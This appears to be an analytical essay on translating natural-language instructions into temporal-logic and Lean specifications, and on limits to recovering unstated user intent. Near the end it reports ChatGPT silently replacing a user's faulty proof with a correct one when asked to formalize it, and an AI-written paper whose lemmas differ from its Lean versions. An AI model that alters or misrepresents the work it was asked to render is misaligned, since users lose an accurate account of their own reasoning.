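Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, cite Gold's result as a reason not to rely on positive examples alone. But they also note that users find it confusing to demonstrate how *not* to do a task. Their tool, LTLTalk, therefore constructs the negative examples itself from one successful run, using two assumptions about the user:

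- The user stops as soon as the task is done, so every shorter version of the run is a failure.
- The user doesn't pick up more than necessary, so the same run with fewer items picked up is also a failure.

For the run ∅, ∅, {b}, this makes the prefixes ∅ and ∅, ∅ failures. True and G¬a allow both prefixes, so the tool can eliminate those two formulas. F b and F b ∧ G¬a remain, and the tool has to use the user's words or ask a question to choose between them.

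One of their examples is the command "take one red item from (7,4)", where the numbers are coordinates on a grid. LTLTalk doesn't know the word "take", so it asks the user to steer a simulated robot through the task. A solver then searches for short formulas that fit the run and the constructed failures, and favours those that share vocabulary with the command. It finds these candidates:

- pick up one red item
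- pick up one item of any colour
- pick up every red item
- cross a wet tile before picking up every red item.

LTLTalk takes the two highest-ranked candidates and builds a simple scene where they lead to different behaviour. It shows the robot picking up a green triangle, and the user rejects this, which eliminates "any colour". It then shows the robot staying dry and taking one of two red items. The user accepts, which leaves only "pick up one red item". LTLTalk adds the command to its grammar in a general form, so it can translate "take every triangle item from (4,0)" without repeating this process.

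Gavran and colleagues tested the tool on ten tasks, with five runs of each. They also tried removing parts of the method:

| Version | Runs that found the intended formula |
|---|---|
| complete method | 38 of 50 |
| without treating shorter runs as failures | 16 of 50 |
| without questions | 15 of 50 |
| without using the words of the command | 9 of 50 |

The complete method asked an average of 2.4 questions per run. The large drop without the command's words shows that a single demonstration determines little, even with the constructed failures. Ten of the 12 unsuccessful runs came from two tasks whose formulas exceeded the tool's length limit.

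Raising the limit solved only one of those two tasks. The other was to "get one item from (1,2) and one from (3,1)", and LTLTalk selected a formula that required the robot to visit (1,2) first. Any single demonstration has to visit the two places in some order, and the formula that fixed the order was shorter than the one that left it open. A second demonstration solved the problem.

These results probably overstate how well the tool works, because the researchers wrote the commands and supplied the demonstrations. The assumptions also limit the tool to learning tasks that a finite run can complete. It can't learn a permanent rule such as "avoid A", because any run that follows such a rule still follows it if cut short.

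*Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Mohammadinejad et al., 2022) describes a related method that produces STL formulas. It interprets the description with a grammatical parser and a pretrained language model, then uses a few demonstrations and clarifying questions to choose a formula. The robot can then learn to satisfy the formula by trial and error. The researchers report high accuracy after a few demonstrations and questions, but a rule-based program answered the questions in place of a real user.

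STL formulas also need numbers, such as a minimum distance, which instructions often omit. Tumova and colleagues list several methods that learn these thresholds from examples. As before, positive examples show only what is acceptable. If a user always steers the robot at least 1.2 metres away from people, the demonstrations show that 1.2 metres is acceptable, but not whether one metre would be too close.

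Words and demonstrations can also fill each other's gaps when a system learns an automaton instead of a formula. In *Learning Automata from Demonstrations, Examples, and Natural Language*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues found that adding a natural-language description greatly reduced the number of demonstrations their method needed.

### Goals or mistakes?

A user's small mistake in a demonstration can make LTLTalk discard the correct formula. Suppose the correct formula is F b, and the user steers the robot to B but accidentally moves it one step further. The tool then treats the run that ends at B as a failure and discards F b. To avoid this, it would need a way to distinguish accidental steps from those that are part of the goal.

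Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in "Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" (2018) that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They describe a person with a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's errors and biases. Together these produce a policy π = p(R), which is what the person would do in every situation. An observer can learn at most π, and many different pairs of p and R produce it. Each of these pairs, for example, has Alice walking around the vase:

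| What Alice wants | How she chooses her actions |
|---|---|
| to keep the vase whole | she does what serves her goal |
| to break the vase | she always does the opposite of what serves her goal |
| nothing at all | she follows fixed reflexes, which happen to lead around vases |

Watching her for longer won't help, because the three pairs agree about what she would do in every possible situation.

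A preference for simplicity doesn't reliably select the sensible explanation over the last two. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Suppose the sensible pair of planner and reward takes N bits to write down. A program can compute Alice's policy by applying that planner to that reward, so describing the policy takes at most N bits plus a small constant. The "reflexes" explanation needs only this description and a short instruction to ignore what she wants, so it is at most slightly longer than the sensible explanation, however complicated Alice is. It could even be shorter, because it doesn't need to specify which parts of her behaviour are goals and which are errors. The "opposite" explanation is also nearly as short as the sensible one, because it just reverses both the goal and the planner.

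Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer can learn what Alice wants only by assuming something about how her behaviour relates to her goals, and that this assumption can't come from her behaviour alone. The methods above all make such an assumption. Shah and colleagues assume that Alice usually chooses actions that serve her preferences, and that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. LTLTalk assumes that users stop when they have finished.

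People infer each other's goals all the time and mostly agree, but they can do so because they already share many assumptions about how people think. A language model may have absorbed a lot of these assumptions from human writing. That would make its guesses more sensible, but it wouldn't show that they are right for a particular user.

Another reply is to learn people's mistakes instead of assuming them. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in "On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (2019). One version of their method observes a person on tasks where the goal is known, learns how that person errs, and uses that to interpret their behaviour on new tasks. But someone has to supply the known goals, and the person has to make the same kinds of mistakes on the new tasks. Another version still makes an assumption about how people err, namely that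 the person is close to optimal.

The user's words seem to make the goal easier to infer, since Alice can say that she wants the vase intact. A translator has to assume that people usually mean what they say, or it could do nothing with an instruction. Talking is also behaviour, so someone who always acts against their goals might speak against them too, but under this assumption the strangest explanations are no longer a practical concern.

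More ordinary explanations of a demonstration remain. A user who always steers around A may want the robot to stay out, may wrongly believe that A is locked, or may just be following a habit. Unlike the three explanations of Alice's behaviour, these predict different behaviour in some situations. If someone tells the user that A is open and they start driving through it, they probably never meant to keep the robot out. If they continue to go around, the robot still can't tell whether they want it to stay out or are just following a habit.

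## Can any translator recover intent the user never expressed?

A robot that can't tell whether a user avoids A on purpose or out of habit has to treat both kinds of user alike, so it will get one of them wrong. The same limit applies to every translator.

### The commonest intent sets the limit

Let e be all the evidence the translator has, including the instruction, the context, any demonstrations and any answers to its questions. Take all the users who would supply exactly this evidence, and let pᵢ be the share of them who have intent i. The translator succeeds if its formula matches the user's intent exactly. Since it can't tell these users apart, it has the same probability tᵢ of returning the formula for intent i whichever of them it is serving. If m is the largest of the shares, its success rate is

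Σ pᵢtᵢ ≤ m Σ tᵢ ≤ m.

The first step replaces every share with the largest one, and the second holds because the probabilities tᵢ can't add up to more than 1. So the translator's success rate can't exceed the share of users who have the most common intent, and it reaches that limit by always returning the formula for that intent.

Suppose 100 people tell a robot to "go to the kitchen" and nothing distinguishes them. As before, k means the robot is in the kitchen. The numbers of users are invented, and the last two columns show whether each user would accept a particular trace.

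| What the user wants | Formula | Users | Robot visits once and never returns | Robot goes in and out forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| get there at some point | F k | 50 | accept | accept |
| go there and stay | F G k | 20 | reject | reject |
| keep going back | G F k | 20 | reject | accept |
| go there, then stay away for good | F(k ∧ X G ¬k) | 10 | accept | reject |

A translator that asks nothing does best by always choosing F k, which is right for 50% of users. If it instead picked formulas at random in proportion to their shares, it would be right 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 34% of the time.

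Now suppose the translator asks each user about the robot that visits once and never returns. For those who accept this trace, it chooses F k and is right for 50 people. For those who reject it, the translator must choose between two equally common formulas and is right for another 20. The total is 70%, and no other yes-or-no question can beat that, because two possible answers lead to at most two formulas. If the translator also asks about the robot that goes in and out forever, each intent has its own pair of answers, so the translator is right for everyone if users answer truthfully.

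In general, n yes-or-no answers can form at most 2ⁿ patterns, so the translator can do no better than being right for the 2ⁿ most common intents. Reaching this limit requires well-chosen questions. Asking "Would any trip that reaches the kitchen be fine?" also makes the translator right 70% of the time after one answer, but it leaves three possible intents among the people who say no, so a second question can raise the total only to 90%.

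### Why a more capable translator faces the same limit

The proof doesn't depend on how the translator works. The probabilities tᵢ could come from a lookup table or from a system far more intelligent than any person. A weak translator may fall short of the limit because it doesn't know which intent is most common or overlooks a clue. For example, users who mention that they are about to mop the hall may be more likely to want the robot to stay in the kitchen. A capable translator can use the remark to distinguish them from other users, but the remark was already part of the evidence.

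A more capable translator can also gather more evidence, for example by asking a better question or looking around the house. That evidence creates smaller groups of indistinguishable users, each with its own limit. This can raise the average limit but never lower it.

The proof assumes that each user has one settled intent, which doesn't depend on what the translator does. It also counts a translation as successful only if the formula matches that intent exactly. A system can satisfy far more users than it translates correctly for. For example, a robot that goes straight to the kitchen and stays there satisfies F k, F G k and G F k, so 90 of the 100 users would be happy with it.

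*Intent Signal Theory* (Peng, 2026) states a related limit for a language model that answers a single prompt. In one example, a user asks for a competitive analysis of a product without mentioning that its customers are businesses, and the model writes a polished analysis of the consumer market. Peng calls such a detail private if the prompt and the model's training contain almost no information about what this user wants. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that processing an input can't add information about something outside it, so no model can do better than a generic guess at a private detail. The argument is valid, but the definition of "private" comes close to assuming the conclusion. The calculation with shares is more useful here because it also covers cases where the translator has some evidence, but not enough.

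### When nearly everyone wants the same thing

The strongest reply is that the largest share is usually close to 100%. Someone who sends a robot to the kitchen doesn't tell it not to break down the door, flood the floor or step on the cat. Almost everyone wants these things avoided, and a translator with ordinary knowledge of human life can assume so. People can leave so much unsaid because they share this background with their listeners. If so, a limit of 50% describes an unusual case, and most unexpressed intent is recoverable.

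A translator can recover unstated requirements that nearly everybody shares, including many that matter most for safety. Almost nobody who asks for a locked door wants it to stay locked in a fire, and almost nobody who asks for a sorted list wants an empty one.

The reply is much weaker for a whole specification, because small chances of being wrong accumulate. Suppose an instruction leaves 50 details open, and for each one 99% of users want the usual thing. If these preferences are independent, only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of users want the usual thing every time, so a translator that always assumes it would get at least one detail wrong for the other 39%. With 99.9% for each detail, the share who always want the usual thing is about 95%. The real shares would probably be higher, since someone with one unusual wish may well have several.

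There is little direct evidence of how predictable unstated details are. Peng removed one kind of detail at a time from complete prompts and checked whether language models supplied what was missing. Of the combinations of detail, model and language, 31.5% counted as predictable and 68.5% as private. Details were most predictable in travel planning and least predictable in business and technical tasks. Peng's figures rely on one scheme with eight kinds of detail. They probably overstate the private share, because people tend to leave out what they expect a listener to guess, whereas the experiment removed details whether or not they were easy to guess.

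Wrong guesses can be hard to notice, though. In the same research, a model judge gave 58.6% of the English outputs and 25.7% of the Chinese outputs a score of 5 for matching the user's goal, even though they reproduced too little of the intended detail. In a sample of 60 outputs, people rated such outputs 3.12 on average.

Shared background helps least when people differ in ways nobody thinks to mention, such as the order in which they do household chores. Some background is also shared only within a profession, such as what hardware engineers mean by "holds".

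### Intent that doesn't exist yet

Suppose someone has left a half-finished jigsaw on the kitchen table and has no settled view about whether a robot should pack it away. A translator then has no intent to recover. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) points out that similar-looking interfaces may be dealing with different problems. A user may not have formed a preference, may have left some details open, or may have decided what they want and failed to communicate it. Better interpretation alone can solve only the last of these problems.

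People's preferences can depend on how someone asks about them. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small win and the other with a smaller chance of a larger win. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher price on the riskier one. If they had been looking up a fixed ranking, both methods should have given the same answer. In "The Construction of Preference" (1995), Slovic argued that people often build their preferences while answering, and that the form of the question affects what they build.

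Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, tested a milder version of this idea with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as neckline or material, participants could state a preference, ask to see examples or ask for a technical explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases where they had asked for examples and 75% where they had asked for an explanation.

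Any written answer counted as a preference, so the study doesn't show how long these preferences lasted or whether other examples would have produced different ones. Saracay and colleagues also built a test with simulated shoppers who become aware of their preferences only when an agent gives the right kind of help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all the preferences at the start. When it had to draw them out over five turns, the agent and shopper together succeeded only 27.6% of the time. However, each simulated shopper, unlike the owner of the jigsaw, had a target item from the beginning, which makes success easy to measure.

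Suppose a robot asks the owner, "Shall I put the jigsaw in its box?" and the owner says yes. If it had instead asked, "Shall I leave the jigsaw where it is and set out the food around it?", the owner might have agreed to that too. Both answers could be sincere. Let b mean that the jigsaw is in its box. The first conversation leads to F b and the second to G ¬b, which contradict each other.

Either way, the robot can end up with a formula that matches what the owner now wants. If we measure success against that final intent, a system could score 100% by deciding for users what they want. This doesn't contradict the limit, because the proof applies to intent that was fixed before the translator got involved, but it does make users' approval after a series of questions poor evidence that the system recovered what they wanted. A better test would put the question differently to similar users,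 or ask the same user again a week later.

Asking is still worthwhile, since people often want help making up their minds. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) recommends presenting suggestions as provisional and letting users revise earlier answers before the system does anything consequential. For the jigsaw, that might mean sliding it onto a tray, which clears the table without breaking up the puzzle.

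### Changing the rules while judging

Even people who start with clear criteria may revise them when they see results. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine professionals write automatic checks for a language model's output. The model had to list up to three well-known people or things mentioned in a tweet. While grading its answers, five of the nine wanted to add criteria or reinterpret the ones they had. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

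For example, two participants had a rule that everything on the list must be a proper noun:

∀x (Listed(x) → ProperNoun(x)).

At first they rejected any answer that broke this rule. After seeing that the number of proper nouns varied across the model's answers, both wanted to require only that *most* items be proper nouns. Their verdicts changed as well as their description, because they had already rejected answers that the new rule would allow. This makes it less plausible that they had always wanted "most" and had described it badly. A perfect translation of the original rule would have been out of date before the session ended. They might also have kept the stricter rule if a better model had written the answers.

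Past grades can be misleading too. One of these two participants twice marked an answer as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was. A system that learned from those grades would treat them as evidence of what the participant wanted.

Some of the disagreements in the study arose because participants meant different things by the same wording. Participants agreed that the list shouldn't include hashtags. Given "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave the company out, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which only looked for the # character, so it suited only the second participant. Shankar and colleagues note that a better language model wouldn't necessarily fix this kind of mismatch, because the participants hadn't put their criteria into words.

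A study of nine people doing a task the researchers supplied can't show how common criteria drift is. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, saw something similar with 12 practitioners who used a language model to score CVs, essays, products or patients. The practitioners discovered their criteria gradually while looking at the scores, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. This study was also small, and some of its researchers had worked on the earlier one.

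People can change a judgment without changing their criteria. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two sets of ratings agreed moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 where 1 would be perfect. But neither the average rating nor the importance people gave to qualities such as originality changed significantly, so much of the variation may have been noise. One person's rating would have had to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 to be confident that their opinion had changed.

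Noise in a user's judgments also limits what a translator can recover. If a user would accept a borderline trace on four days out of five, any fixed formula will disagree with them about it at least one day in five. Asking several times can reveal the user's usual answer, but the user may want a different one on a given day.

### Do Quine and Kripke make the limit worse?

Two well-known philosophical arguments seem to raise a much more serious problem for translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine imagines a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since the two always appear together. The linguist can't settle the question by asking whether this is the same gavagai as before, because that requires translating "same", and the linguist can adjust that translation to fit either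 meaning. Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

Quine's indeterminacy of translation adds little to the limit on recovering intent. Someone's intent, as defined here, is the set of behaviours they would accept if shown them, and that set is the same under Quine's rival translations. A robot told to stop whenever there is a gavagai ahead would stop at the same moments whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part".

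Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) describes someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and who now says that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum the person has done fits both meanings. Recalling the rule they had in mind doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule too. The sceptic concludes that no fact about the person makes it true that they meant "plus".

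A similar sceptic could suggest that a user who says "always" means "always, until the year 2100". This isn't worrying as a point about evidence, because hardly anyone means that and a translator that ignores this possibility will almost never be wrong.

Defining intent as what the user "would accept if shown" is open to Kripke's objection that people's dispositions are finite and include their mistakes, so they can't determine what someone means by a rule that covers infinitely many cases. LTL traces are infinite, so nobody can look at a whole one, and people sometimes misjudge what they do see. A user's intent must therefore be what they would accept if they understood the trace correctly, and someone has to decide what counts as understanding it correctly. Kripke's answer to the sceptic is that a community's agreement gives us our standards for following a rule, and translators already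 rely on that kind of agreement. Kripke's doubt also applies to a logician's use of the operator G, so it doesn't show that translating English is any harder than following other rules.

### A number that may not exist

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a different kind of limit, from the theory of computation. Its example is a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients and picks one of them, p. The textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

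The algebra works for any number r, but the textbook never showed that r exists. If the polynomial is 2x₁ − n, the equation has a solution for n = 0 but not for n = 1, so r is 1/2. If it is x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 is always a solution, so no n fits the definition and r doesn't exist.

A translation into Lean can hide this. Lean's standard function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 for an empty set. A direct translation of the second case therefore gives n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts a proof that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1. The theorem is true, but it is about a number that the textbook's definition doesn't provide.

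Bastounis and colleagues argue that a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark if r doesn't exist. To do this reliably, it would have to decide, for any polynomial, whether n exists. They prove that no algorithm can do this for polynomials with nine or more unknowns.

The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it in every case. A later theorem about equations makes it possible to build, for any program, a polynomial p such that p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. For that polynomial, the textbook's number exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.

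Deciding whether a program stops on every input is harder than the halting problem, because it would remain unsolvable even with a device that could tell whether a program stops on a particular input. One could use the device to test inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would eventually find an input on which the program runs forever, if there is one. But if the program stops on every input, the search never ends. Logicians have proved that no other way of using the device always gives a correct answer either.

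Bastounis and colleagues then complicate the definition by alternating "there is" and "for all", which produces harder and harder problems. No finite level of the standard hierarchy of such problems covers them all, so the researchers describe faithful translation as harder than any computational problem.

That description is much broader than what they proved. The result covers a translator that must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with a correct statement that none exists. A translator that may also answer "I don't know" can avoid every mistake by abstaining in hard cases, but it will leave some translatable statements untranslated.

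It can also make the hidden presupposition explicit. Let L(n) mean that n is the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution. Then the translator can write

∀n (L(n) → (1/(n + 1) + 1)² = (1/(n + 1))² + 2/(n + 1) + 1).

Simple algebra proves this formula whether or not such an n exists. One could object that the textbook takes the existence of r for granted, while this version makes it a condition. Replacing "∀n (L(n) → …)" with "∃n (L(n) ∧ …)" makes existence part of the claim. The translator can state that version in Lean too, although proving it may be very hard. The translator can write either formula without knowing whether n exists.

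Philosophers have long argued about which treatment is more faithful. In 1905, Bertrand Russell analysed "the present King of France is bald" as including the claim that there is such a king, so the sentence is false if there isn't one. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that the sentence only presupposes a king, and that the question of its truth doesn't arise without one. Bastounis and colleagues are closer to Strawson when they demand that the translator refuse to translate.

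The remark about r has only one reading, although they call the problem one of resolving ambiguity. Its presupposition may or may not be true, and the textbook's author may not know either. A user who says "go to the kitchen" can clarify in a few words which of the four formulas they meant. A device that could decide every question in arithmetic would solve the problem about r, but it couldn't determine which kitchen formula the user wanted.

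Lahiri distinguishes translating a complete text from formalizing an incomplete request. The result about r concerns only the translation of complete texts. It also doesn't carry over to the temporal formulas used for robots. Algorithms can always decide whether an LTL formula is satisfiable and whether it is realizable, although the calculation may take far too long in practice.

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* warns that an argument may be wrong even if Lean accepts its translation. In one test, a user gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factors. This helps someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it could mislead someone who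 wants to check their own reasoning.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a far more important proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an AI-generated proof, in both a written paper and a Lean version, that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. The Lean version proves the theorem, but some of the paper's intermediate results differ from their Lean counterparts. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function using control of four further derivatives of its input. The Lean version requires five, so it is weaker. A bound involving the fluid's pressure also has a different form and a different proof in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the paper's argument is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the Lean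 code reflects a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Readers can therefore rely on the theorem, but anyone building on one of the paper's lemmas should first check that the Lean version proves the same lemma.
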